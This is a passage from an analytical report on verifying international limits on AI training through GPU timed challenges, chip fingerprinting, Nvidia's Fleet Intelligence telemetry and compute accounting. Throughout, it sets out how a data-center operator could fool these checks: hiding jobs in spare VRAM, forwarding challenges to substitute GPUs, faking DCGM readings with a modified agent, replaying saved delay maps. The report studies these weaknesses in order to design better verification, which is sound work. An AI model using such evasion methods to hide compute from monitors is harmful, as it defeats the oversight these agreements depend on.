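The puzzle combines this multiplication with a random search. The GPU derives two matrices from the verifier's seed, multiplies them and hashes the product. If the hash isn't below the target, it derives two new matrices and tries again. By the paper's definition, difficulty 8 requires 256 attempts on average and difficulty 10 requires 1,024. The average solving times should therefore be at least 18 and 73 seconds, respectively.

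The published averages are 0.238 and 1.321 seconds, which are more than 50 times too short. Either the program did far less work per attempt than the paper describes, or it measured difficulty in some other way. The average for difficulty 10 was also 1.321 seconds in one experiment but 2.258 seconds in the other, with the same matrix size and no language model running. The slowdowns in the table are still evidence that a running model slows a matrix puzzle, but we can't use these times to work out how much of the H100 the puzzle occupied.

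At this matrix size, the verifier's five random checks take about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly 1/2,200 of the number needed for one multiplication. The verifier also has to regenerate the more than two billion entries of the two original matrices from the seed.

Sending the product back is the larger burden. Its roughly 1.07 billion entries take up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. At 0.1 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes 43 seconds, while the chip might have calculated the product in 70 milliseconds. One product from each of the 4,000 chips would come to about 17 terabytes. The combined hash in the basic procedure doesn't solve this, because the verifier can't run the random checks on a hash and would have to repeat the multiplication to know what the hash should be. A practical compromise would be for the verifier to collect hashes from every chip and demand the full product from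 a random few.

Delay chains don't have this problem. Their answers are short, and a verifier that chooses the modulus (the fixed number that each step divides by) and keeps its prime factors secret can calculate the answers by a shortcut. It can then check the combined hash directly.

Rounding is another difficulty for matrix puzzles. Tensor cores usually work with rounded numbers, so even a correctly computed product won't match the verifier's calculation exactly. Monfared and colleagues suggest either accepting small differences or using exact arithmetic. Accepting small differences looks unsafe when the puzzle also requires a hash below a target. The operator could calculate one product and keep changing the last digits of a single entry until the hash is low enough. Every version would pass the random checks, and each new attempt would take a little hashing instead of a full multiplication.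 Exact arithmetic would prevent this, but the puzzle might run more slowly on hardware built for rounded numbers.

### Is the data still in VRAM?

In the memory residency test, the GPU uses the verifier's fresh random numbers to scramble the block of data it has been holding in VRAM, then computes a hash that depends on data at unpredictable locations. The answer should come late if the operator has moved the block to host memory to make room for a model.

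Monfared and colleagues tested this with a 60-gigabyte block on an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. In 550 trials, they placed the block either in VRAM or in the host's memory. The response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to distinguish. They remained distinguishable when the challenge came over a remote network, and when the GPU had read the block shortly beforehand to speed up its answer.

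The researchers then ran language models alongside the block. Qwen2.5-72B needs about 48 gigabytes, so the model and the block together exceeded the GPU's memory by 12 gigabytes. Part of the block moved to the host's memory, and the answers came visibly later than with the two smaller models, which fit in the GPU's memory with the block.

But a hidden job can also fit beside the block. The 60-gigabyte block left 36 gigabytes free, and the memory test cannot detect what an operator does there. Across 4,000 such chips, the free memory totals 144 terabytes. Standard training methods take roughly 16 bytes per weight plus working space, so this would be enough to train a model with several trillion weights. For chips declared idle, the block therefore has to fill nearly all the memory.

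How much of the block the GPU reads in each test also matters. The researchers estimate the extra delay as the block's size divided by the speed of PCIe. An H100's PCIe connection carries at most about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so fetching all 60 gigabytes should take about 0.94 seconds, compared with about 0.02 seconds from VRAM. In a gap of 350 milliseconds, the GPU could fetch only about 22 gigabytes, a little over a third of the block, and less if it fetches the data in small, scattered pieces.

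The paper's descriptions leave it unclear whether the GPU fetched the whole block. In one place, the GPU scans the whole block to scramble it. In another, each test computes "a single hash over a fixed region of VRAM", and each copy of the hash function has just 1 mebibyte of working memory. The measured gap suggests that the GPU did not fetch the whole block, but the gap is reported only as "more than 350 milliseconds", which leaves some doubt.

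If the test always reads the same 22 gigabytes, the operator can leave those in place and use the chip's other 74 gigabytes for a hidden job. If the random numbers select locations throughout the block, moving any large part of it will delay the answer. With a tenth of the block missing, the delay would be about 35 milliseconds. That should be measurable on a steady connection, but the operator could hide it if the verifier set the time limit halfway between the two cases in the experiment, about 175 milliseconds above a normal answer.

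The experiments also tested hiding the block only in the host's memory. In many servers, NVLink connects the GPUs directly, and an H100 can receive about 450 gigabytes per second this way. An operator could move the block to a neighboring GPU and fetch it all in about 0.13 seconds, well under half the gap the researchers measured. To prevent this, the verifier would have to test all the GPUs in a server at once, with a different block on each, so that no neighbor had room for a second one.

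### The cost to honest work

The researchers also compared the four methods while a language model served requests continuously for ten minutes. The computing puzzles ran without a break, while the memory tests arrived about once a minute on average.

| Method | Power | GPU memory | Model's output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Clearly higher | Substantial, for repeated hashing | Noticeably lower |
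| Delay chains | Clearly higher | Substantial, for working data | Noticeably lower |
| Matrix puzzle | Clearly higher | Substantial, for working data | Lower, because it competes for tensor cores |
| Memory residency test | Almost unchanged | Very large (60 GB in the main test) | Almost unchanged |

The memory test seems by far the best choice for the 6,000 working chips, but only if their models leave enough memory for the block. A 96-gigabyte chip can't hold both an 80-gigabyte model and a 60-gigabyte block, so the operator would have to spread the model over more chips or keep fetching part of it from the host. Monfared and colleagues note that this would greatly reduce the model's output, and they treat that loss as a deterrent to hidden work, but an honest operator with a large model would suffer it too.

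Puzzles would not displace any work on the 4,000 idle chips, but they would use a lot of power. H100s that solve puzzles around the clock could draw up to 700 watts each, or 2.8 megawatts in total. A power meter can also flag a job on a chip that is supposed to be quiet, but it is much less useful when the verifier's puzzles keep the chip at full load.

### From a clear gap to an error rate

Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report false positive or false negative rates, and they leave for later the statistical work of turning the time gaps into decisions. Without those rates, a verifier can't know how often a test will be wrong, even when the gap between two sets of measurements is large.

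Even if all 550 answers came from honest chips and none arrived late, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent, by a standard statistical rule. At one test a minute, 4,000 chips take 240,000 tests an hour, so that rate would mean more than a thousand false alarms an hour. The real rate may be far lower, since the gap was so wide, but showing that would take many more trials on many chips, including hot ones and ones with congested connections.

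The rate of missed violations is harder to estimate because it depends on what the operator does. The experiments compared a block entirely in VRAM with one entirely in the host's memory, then let large models push part of the block out of VRAM. An operator would instead look for the largest amount of data it could move out without missing the deadline. It would be useful to measure how the detection rate changes as the operator moves 1, 5 or 10 gigabytes.

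### When another chip answers

These tests all show that some chip had free capacity, but the verifier wants to know whether the declared chip did. An operator could forward the challenge to an identical GPU, return that GPU's answer and keep using the declared chip for secret work.

Monfared and colleagues try to rule out other types of chip. GPUs of different models add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ slightly. The researchers propose running a fixed calculation, turning its rounding errors into a short fingerprint, and using this as a key to scramble the block in the memory test. A different model would produce a different key and therefore a wrong answer. Every H100 of the same kind should have the same fingerprint, so the researchers accept that an identical GPU can answer correctly.

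The fingerprint is weak even for that limited purpose. If the calculation and its input are fixed, an operator can run it once on an H100 and copy the resulting key to any other machine. The researchers don't consider it a secure binding. The verifier could make copying harder by asking for a new calculation each time, but it would then need its own H100 to compute the correct result.

A deadline doesn't rule out help from a distant GPU either. One of the charts for the memory test gives a network delay of 25 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a verifier who allows 25 milliseconds for the round trip could be receiving answers from a GPU 2,500 kilometers away. For a puzzle that takes 5 seconds, the same delay adds only half a percent to the response time.

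How much an operator gains by using spare GPUs to answer the challenges depends on how the verifier schedules its tests. If each of the 4,000 idle chips gets a 5-second puzzle once a minute, and the verifier spreads the puzzles evenly, one spare GPU can answer for 12 chips, so about 330 spares would cover the whole group. If the verifier challenges all 4,000 chips at once, the operator needs 4,000 spares. The memory test is stricter because each chip holds its own block. A spare with 96 gigabytes has room for only one 60-gigabyte block, so it can answer for only one chip, even if the challenges come at different times.

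An operator with 4,000 undeclared H100s might use them as stand-ins, rather than run the secret job on them, if they are scattered among small sites. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, so the scattered chips can't easily train a large model together, but each can still answer puzzles. They could answer in place of 4,000 well-connected chips in the declared data center while those chips run the secret job.

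The operator could also use the 6,000 working chips to answer puzzles for some of the "idle" ones, if it has exaggerated how much capacity the declared work needs. Testing all 10,000 chips at once would expose this only if the verifier knew how much spare capacity to expect.

### Tying an answer to a program

*SAGE*, which researchers at ETH Zurich and KAUST presented in July 2023, addresses the related problem of knowing which program produced an answer. A verifier that trusts the result of the timed checksum can use the checked program to run further tests on the chip.

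The team's presentation slides list three reasons for doing attestation in software. Protected hardware environments for GPUs were not yet widespread, the technology was still changing, and flaws in hardware attestation are impossible to patch. Nvidia now offers a confidential-computing mode, which weakens the first reason, but published attacks on such protections support the third. The researchers concluded that *SAGE* was already practical on GPUs without special hardware support.

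That conclusion is based on one type of chip. The released code requires an A100, according to its listing on Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software. It can run with SGX, Intel's protected environment for code on the host's processor, or with a simulation of it. Each other type of GPU would need its own carefully tuned checksum program, because the time limit has to match the fastest possible honest calculation.

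*SAGE* would stop an operator from secretly replacing the verifier's test program on a given A100, but it wouldn't show which A100 was running it. An identical chip elsewhere could run the genuine program at the same speed. A newer, faster GPU might run an altered program and still meet the deadline set for an A100.

### Tying an answer to a chip

To identify one chip, a verifier needs a property that differs between chips of the same model. Attestation keys work if the verifier trusts the manufacturer. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) look for a property that needs no keys. They consider a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check that the provider hasn't swapped it for another.

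The method measures how long each SM takes to read from different regions of the GPU's memory system. An SM close to a region gets its data slightly sooner than one farther away. The program makes the SMs take turns so that they don't slow each other down. It times a chain of reads in which each read gives the address of the next, and produces a map of the delays in clock cycles.

The map hardly changes while the chip is working. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, fully busy for six hours and measured its map about once a minute. An SM's delay typically varied by 0.09 cycles, against an average delay of about 350 cycles, and each map had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the first. A verifier could therefore take such measurements on the 6,000 working chips as well as the idle ones, but it couldn't use the map to tell which chips are busy.

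The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A simple classifier used each SM's pattern of delays to assign all 358 SMs to the right GPU, even after the researchers removed differences in average delay. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting SMs. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier studies for the claim that two GPUs of the same model have different maps. Their own result doesn't show that a verifier could distinguish individual H100s in a group of 10,000.

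The method is more convincing as a check on the type of chip. The test found no separate groups of SMs on an older V100. An H200 had two groups of 66 SMs, and reading from the other group's part of the memory system took 31 cycles longer. A B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, had two groups of 74, and crossing between them added 30 cycles. An operator who declared a B200 but ran the program honestly on an H200 would produce the wrong pattern.

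Alpay and Alpay combine the map with a location check. They sent signals to the rented B200 from measurement devices around the world and used the travel times to limit how far away it could be. Apart from one device with an impossible reading, 168 devices placed it within 44 kilometers of the claimed data center. An operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so the check limits how far away a substitute could be, though it doesn't rule out one in the same building.

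The location check alone is vulnerable to forwarding, because a machine at the declared site can answer the timing signals while the real work happens elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the delay map fixes this weakness, since the substitute's map would differ from that of the chip the verifier originally measured.

This argument fails if the operator controls the software that reports the map. The operator can measure the map on the declared chip, save it, and later send the saved numbers with a little random variation while another GPU answers the puzzle. The researchers combine the results into a certificate with cryptographic hashes, which show whether anyone has changed the data since the certificate was made, but not whether the data came from the GPU. The certificate as defined also includes no fresh random number from the verifier.

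The verifier can't measure the delays directly over a network either. Thirty clock cycles on the B200 last about 15 billionths of a second, while network delays can easily vary by a thousandth of a second. The verifier could ask for millions of reads in a random order, so that the small differences add up to a measurable total. But an operator who knows the map could calculate how long the declared chip would need, and delay a faster substitute's answer until then.

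Alpay and Alpay offer their certificate for cooperative hosts and do not claim that it is tamper-proof. In their setting, the customer runs the measuring program, and the provider might substitute a cheaper GPU. Between rival states, the operator has far more reason to forge the map, so the verifier would need to control the program that measures it or have an inspector confirm which machine is responding.

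## What runs in data centers today

Data centers continuously collect telemetry from AI chips because a chip that sits idle or overheats costs its owner money. The owner collects these readings for its own use, so it has no reason to falsify them. An outside verifier needs evidence it can trust even when the owner wants to mislead it, and deployed systems provide much less of that. The closest deployed system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which sends readings outside the operator's building and now has a role in US export audits.

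### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and runs in its own cloud. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each host. The agent collects readings, mainly through DCGM, and sends them to Nvidia, which displays them to the operator on a dashboard. The service is free, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

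The data that Nvidia says the agent sends includes GPU utilization, SM activity, tensor activity, memory-bandwidth activity, memory used, power, clock speeds, temperature, and traffic over PCIe and NVLink. It also includes each GPU's serial number and the host's public internet address. All nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses to recognize training are on the list. The classifier used readings taken once a second, though, and the operator can change how often the agent collects data.

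The service is built for owners, who want to know when a working chip goes idle, so it offers an optional alert when utilization falls below a chosen level. A verifier watching the 4,000 supposedly idle chips would want an alert when utilization rises.

The operator also decides which machines take part. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, one command enrolls a host and another removes it, after which Nvidia receives nothing more from it. Nvidia can still notice when a host stops reporting, because newer agents regularly send a signal that they are running. A single missing GPU is less obvious. If NVML can't detect one of the GPUs in a host, the agent now reports the others and leaves that one out, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes.

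Sending the data to Nvidia helps a verifier because an operator who forges readings must do so when sending them, before knowing what an inspector will later compare them with. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* shows that the customer can change this period.

### What the chip signs

Nvidia calls the service GPU Health and writes on a product page that the agent "gathers and signs evidence using on-device certificates". A reader could take "evidence" to include utilization and get the impression that the chip signs all of this data.

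In the technical documentation, "evidence" means only the measurements used in attestation. The attestation results described in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* cover things like the chip's certificates, the reference files for its driver and firmware, and its architecture, but not how busy the chip is.

The agent sends activity readings to Nvidia by a different route, using an access token that it receives when the operator enrolls the host. Nvidia's documentation describes the chip signing its identity and configuration, but does not describe any signature by the chip on these readings.

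| Data | What vouches for it | What that establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and settings | The GPU's signature | A genuine chip holds approved firmware |
| Utilization, power, memory and other activity readings | The agent's access token | Someone with a valid token sent these numbers |
| Inventory report, as a signed PDF | Nvidia's signature, added by its cloud service | Nvidia issued the report from the data it had |

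The signed PDF, which Nvidia added in version 1.5, could also mislead an auditor. Nvidia's signature shows that nobody has changed the report since Nvidia produced it. If the agent sent a false serial number, the PDF would include it and the signature would still be valid.

An operator could send false activity readings without modifying the driver. The agent gets its readings from a DCGM service at an address the operator can set. The operator could presumably enter the address of a program that imitates DCGM and reports 4,000 idle chips. The operator could also use the published source code to build an agent that makes up readings. The agent reports its own version number, so a modified agent could report the number that Nvidia expects.

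Even the signed part covers only newer chips:

| Generation | Example | Telemetry | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

If the 10,000 declared chips are H100s, Fleet Intelligence therefore gives no signed proof of their identity, only the serial numbers and other identifiers that the host reports. Even honest hosts can get these wrong. For example, version 1.3 fixed a bug that gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number. An H100 can produce attestation reports in confidential-computing mode, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't use those reports.

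Nvidia's *DEB Installation* guide limits the service's attestation on Blackwell and newer chips to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, so the host is an ordinary computer under the operator's control. Nvidia runs the integrity check once a day or on request, so a pass also leaves most of the day unchecked.

### The new rule for foreign cloud companies

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, will have to use Fleet Intelligence. The purpose, according to the Nvidia press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also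 continue to inspect customers' sites after shipping the chips.

Fleet Intelligence collects activity readings, but the audits check which chips a company has and where they are, so nothing in this program verifies what the chips are doing. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips were a neocloud in Europe. An audit might confirm that all 10,000 are in the declared building, and the company would pass whether 4,000 of them were idle or training a secret model.

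The rule addresses an earlier criticism. When Nvidia first announced the service, it was optional, and the company stressed that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to use it. Non-US neoclouds will no longer have that choice. But a smuggler who has no dealings with Nvidia can still choose not to install the agent, and the rule as announced doesn't cover US companies or other kinds of buyers.

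Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* notes that Nvidia did not say how many GPUs should be covered, so nobody can calculate the percentage covered. For comparison, Nvidia says its own DGX Cloud has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

How the audits will work is also unclear. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties.

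Some of the location data that the agent sends is weak evidence. The operator can type in the "compute zone", a label for the site. The host's public internet address is harder to choose, but a host that connects through a proxy server will appear to be wherever the proxy is.

Even a reliable location check would not show who is using the chip. Trading Center gives the example of a company that rents a server to an authorized customer and later lets someone else use it remotely. The server stays in the same room, so the location check gives the same result. Separate Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

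Legislation has also focused on location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. That version of the bill does not require reports on what a chip is computing.

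### What routine telemetry shows on a research cluster

Research clusters give a better picture of what honest telemetry looks like. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, studies Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California that has 1,792 GPU hosts with four A100s each. The paper analyzes DCGM readings taken every 10 seconds in March 2025 and matches them to 75,703 jobs.

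Perlmutter's staff set up the monitoring, and the scientists who run jobs can't change how often it takes readings. The data is therefore a fairly trustworthy record of what users do, but a verifier would have to distrust the staff as well.

The most relevant result for timed challenges is about memory use. Some of Perlmutter's A100s have 40 gigabytes of VRAM and others have 80, and users specifically requested the larger kind for 2,947 jobs. At their peak, 55 percent of these jobs used no more than half of the memory, and 12 percent used less than a fifth. Only 17 percent reached 90 percent or more. Readings taken every 10 seconds can miss short spikes, so the true peaks may be somewhat higher.

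These figures show that a memory residency test proves little when its block fills only part of the chip's memory. If a verifier fills half of an 80-gigabyte A100's memory and checks that the data stays there, about 55 percent of the jobs could have run in the other half without moving any of it. If the block fills 80 percent, roughly 12 percent of the jobs still fit. In the laboratory test by Monfared and colleagues, the block took up 60 of 96 gigabytes, a share between these two cases.

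An operator who wants to hide work can also choose a job that fits in the available VRAM, or split a larger one across more chips. Filling almost all of the VRAM on the 4,000 idle chips would prevent this with little burden on the operator, since no declared job needs the space.

Choosing a block size for the 6,000 working chips is harder, because each job leaves a different amount of memory free. On Perlmutter, 85 percent of jobs ran on a single host, for an average of about 55 minutes. A verifier on such a cluster would have to resize the block many times a day, and would depend on the operator to say how much memory each new job needs.

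Perlmutter's jobs are mostly scientific simulations, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to an AI company, which has a strong incentive to fill its expensive memory. About 44 percent of the jobs used only the circuits for high-precision arithmetic, which AI work rarely needs, and only about 28 percent made noticeable use of the tensor cores.

The data also shows that chips assigned to a job can sit idle. Perlmutter gives every job at least one whole host, even if the user needs only one GPU. In 12 percent of the four-GPU jobs, three of the GPUs were never used. Average GPU utilization was highest in jobs that used between 33 and 512 GPUs, at only about 48 percent. An operator could therefore list a chip as assigned to declared work that hardly uses it, leaving plenty of time for other work.

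Some readings were impossible, such as a GPU utilization above 100 percent. Cankur and colleagues suspect that a counter had overflowed. They removed these readings, which made up less than one in a million. At that rate, 4,000 chips that each give a reading every 10 seconds could produce up to about 1,000 impossible values a month, and a verifier would need to know that these are not a sign of tampering.

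The researchers also removed all readings from GPUs with no job assigned, and all jobs with an average utilization below 1 percent. This is sensible for a study of how jobs behave, but it discards the data that would show what idle chips report over a month of normal operation, including how often they look active when nobody is using them.

### Timed challenges in commercial use

GPU rental networks are the most obvious commercial users for timed challenges. Some rent out chips owned by strangers, who can earn more by passing off a cheaper card as an H100. A puzzle with a deadline could expose the cheaper card. But the published measurements still come from laboratories. No rental network appears to have published first-hand results showing how well a timed challenge works on its chips, including how often honest owners fail it or cheaters pass.

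Nvidia has built an optional software feature that estimates a chip's location from how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. It uses the GPU's confidential-computing capabilities. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately but not yet released it. An Nvidia official compared its precision to that of other internet-based location services.

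This check measures the network, so a quick reply is evidence that the chip is nearby. It is not evidence that the chip is idle, because a chip can reply promptly to a short message while running a large job. Nvidia could add a puzzle to the exchange, but it would then face the problems seen in the laboratory, such as an identical chip answering in place of the declared one.

### What it would take to sign activity readings

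A firmware update could have the chip sign its activity readings together with a fresh random number from the verifier. This is the fastest option, and the only one that could improve the telemetry of chips already in data centers without new hardware. Some people in the chip industry informally estimate that a firmware change takes a few weeks at best, and more realistically one or two months. The release notes for Fleet Intelligence, up to version 1.6, do not list this signing feature.

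Those estimates cover ordinary firmware changes, and this one might take longer. The code that signs attestation reports would need direct access to the activity counters, and it isn't publicly known how easily existing chips would allow that. Nvidia would also have to convince the verifier that the new firmware reports activity accurately, which is difficult if the verifier is a rival state that can't read the source code. Attestation could at least confirm which Blackwell and newer chips had the update installed.

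Signed readings would stop an operator from changing numbers in the driver, in DCGM or in the agent. The operator could still short-circuit the power sensor on the circuit board, and the chip would then sign a false number.

Changes to the circuit board take longer, perhaps a few months for something as simple as an extra microcontroller. This controller could compute fingerprints of the model weights that the host sends to the GPU. A few thousand different sets of weights would suggest inference, while a huge number would suggest that the weights are changing, as they do in training. However, a GPU can update weights in its own VRAM without sending them back through the host, so the controller could miss the changes that would indicate training. It might work better on the 4,000 chips declared idle, where the arrival of any weights would contradict the declaration.

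Changing the chip itself probably takes more than two years. Even if Nvidia could start immediately, the first generation to include the changes would be Feynman, which follows Rubin and is due in 2028. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on chips without these changes, and most chips in use would still be older ones for years afterwards.

Verifiers could begin collecting better reference data much sooner. Under a September 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centers would publish telemetry from their AI jobs, labeled with what each job was doing. AI companies are unlikely to share such labels for their large training runs, and individual researchers, who can label their jobs, rarely have access to large clusters. Public projects that train open models have large training runs and labels they can share. The proposed starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than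 10,000 GH200s, which researchers used to train an open language model called Apertus.

Such an archive would help most with the gaps in Rahman and Tajdari's data, which comes from short runs on a few GPUs. It would not show how well a detector catches cheating, because only centers with nothing to hide would volunteer. Yang and colleagues also found that one of the GH200's GPU power readings includes the CPU, so a classifier trained on GH200 data from Alps might learn patterns that don't appear on an H100. To be useful for checking idle chips, the archive would have to include the readings between jobs, which the Perlmutter study threw away.

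## From one chip to a whole data center

None of the checks described so far can account for every second on every chip. An agreement that limits large training runs doesn't need them to, because such a run takes many chips and a lot of time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart use this fact in an argument they call compute accounting. The operator shows that its chips were idle or running permitted work nearly all the time, leaving too little unexplained time for a violation. As in the other design studies of international agreements, Scher and Thiergart reason about how the checks would work but don't test them.

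### Counting chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The 4,000 chips that the operator calls idle provide 8.64 million chip-hours in 90 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a hidden training run reached 40 percent of that speed, the chips could perform

8.64 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a check limits hidden use to 5 percent of the time. That allows at most 432,000 chip-hours of hidden use, or about 6 × 10²³ operations. If the agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the verifier could accept this result without knowing what any chip did in any particular hour.

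The margin is smaller than it looks because a hidden run could last longer than 90 days. At this rate, it would pass 10²⁴ operations after about 145 days. The estimate also assumes 40 percent utilization, the share of peak speed that a job reaches. Baker and colleagues note that utilization varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. At 90 percent, the same 5 percent of the time would allow 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, although work squeezed into scattered minutes would probably run far less efficiently.

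The verifier also has to count unexplained time on the other 6,000 chips. If it is also 5 percent, the total for all 10,000 comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer for small violations that add up, for example by setting the limit for each part of the verification at half the overall limit.

Most of the unexplained computing will probably come from the working chips. During training, a chip often repeats calculations instead of storing their results, because this saves memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else. On 6,000 chips over 90 days, the same proportional gap would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times what the 5 percent check leaves on the idle chips.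 This is an upper limit, since skipping the repeats takes extra memory.

Honest operators can also fail to account for all of their chips' time. In one of Baker and colleagues' methods, the verifier counts the hours when chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. Suppose an operator performed 10²⁵ operations of declared work. At an assumed 40 percent of peak speed, the work should take 6.9 million chip-hours. If the software only reached 35 percent, the work actually took 7.9 million, leaving about a million chip-hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help such operators make their software more efficient. The operators might pay for this help, since it would lower their power bills.

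The accounting is simpler when the verifier can show that a chip couldn't have taken part in a large run. In Scher and Thiergart's main example, inspectors would limit communication by dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers, but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The verifier then wouldn't need to know how efficiently the declared work ran. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slower connections, though, which weakens this approach.

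### Alarms over 4,000 chips

A check that works well on one chip can still produce more false alarms than a verifier can handle across a data center. Kimpson's current detector raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours on an idle chip. If that rate held for every chip, 4,000 chips would produce about 480 false alarms an hour, or roughly a million in 90 days.

A rate estimated from a single alarm is uncertain. Even if false alarms occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 2,700 an hour. The table uses 480 an hour to compare the verifier's options. The error rates for the confirming test are invented.

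| The verifier's rule | False alarms per hour | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 480 | None |
| Raise the threshold until a tenth of the false alarms remain | 48 | Misses hidden work that only just crossed the old threshold |
| Confirm each alarm with a separate test that wrongly flags 1 percent of idle chips and catches 90 percent of hidden jobs | 5 | Loses a tenth of the hidden jobs that the first test caught |
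| Watch 59 chips chosen at random | 7 | 95 percent chance of watching at least one of 200 cheating chips |

There may be little room to raise the threshold, because the best-disguised training in Kimpson's recordings, which ran alongside declared inference, scored only just above it. A full training job on an otherwise idle chip should be easier to spot, but a light, intermittent job might not be.

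A confirming test reduces false alarms this much only if its errors have different causes from those of the first test. Kimpson's detector flagged far more idle recordings on one day than on the other, which suggests that its errors come in clusters. If so, repeating the same test a few minutes later would often repeat the same mistake. A memory reading or a timed challenge would be a better second test, but it would have to come within seconds, before the operator could stop the hidden job.

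The verifier could also flag only chips that raise alarms repeatedly. An honest idle chip would average about three false alarms a day. If false alarms were independent, a threshold of 12 a day would wrongly flag one of the 4,000 chips about every five days. But an operator who knew the rule could run one long job on each chip, which might set off a single alarm lasting hours, so the verifier would also need to count the time each chip spends in alarm. Because false alarms cluster, one bad day could also push hundreds of honest chips over the limit.

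Sampling works well against large violations. If an operator uses 200 of the 4,000 chips, or 5 percent, for secret work, the chance that 59 randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent. Spreading the same work over all 4,000 chips doesn't help, because every watched chip would then be busy with it for 72 minutes a day. Sampling is much weaker against small violations, because with only 20 chips doing secret work, the chance of watching at least one falls to 26 percent.

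The operator must not know which chips the verifier is watching. A sensor clamped to a power cable is easy to see, so the verifier would have to install sensors on all 4,000 chips and secretly choose which recordings to analyze. Analyzing only some of the recordings reduces the number of alarms but not the cost of the equipment. Baker and colleagues mention one sensor per server rack as a cheaper option with larger errors.

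Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks on the chips, demand a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties. Even asking for an explanation is impractical 480 times an hour. If the operator had to switch off each flagged chip until an inspector arrived, 94 percent of the chips correctly declared idle would be off within a day.

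### What the chip itself could certify

A trustworthy record from inside the chip would replace much of this guesswork. Baker and colleagues describe a possible design based on secure boot, a hardware feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software would make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. To stop the operator from deleting a certificate, the chip would keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued. If a chip was idle for 90 days, its count should be the same at the end as at the beginning.

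The count is meaningful only if the approved software was running the whole time. One suggestion is to build a second counter into the hardware that advances whenever the chip runs without that software. Another is to demand signed proof of the firmware at random times, with a short deadline. This resembles a timed challenge, but it tests which software is on the chip, not whether the chip has free capacity.

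Baker and colleagues think on-chip mechanisms could eventually give the clearest view of a chip's work, since every other method infers it from outside. But they judge that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security technologies. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacturing, and replacing the 10,000 declared chips would cost $300 million at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume. The certificates also have an unsolved problem, because an operator could disguise a model's weights as some other kind of data.

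Harack, Trager and colleagues give a similar timeline in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. In one scheme they propose, states would build separate devices solely for verification and install them in data centers. The scheme also needs a data center that both sides have checked and can use for confidential tests. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that many small data centers can train a model together with little loss of efficiency. Even so, the five years are an estimate for engineering that nobody has done yet.

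### Why one check isn't enough

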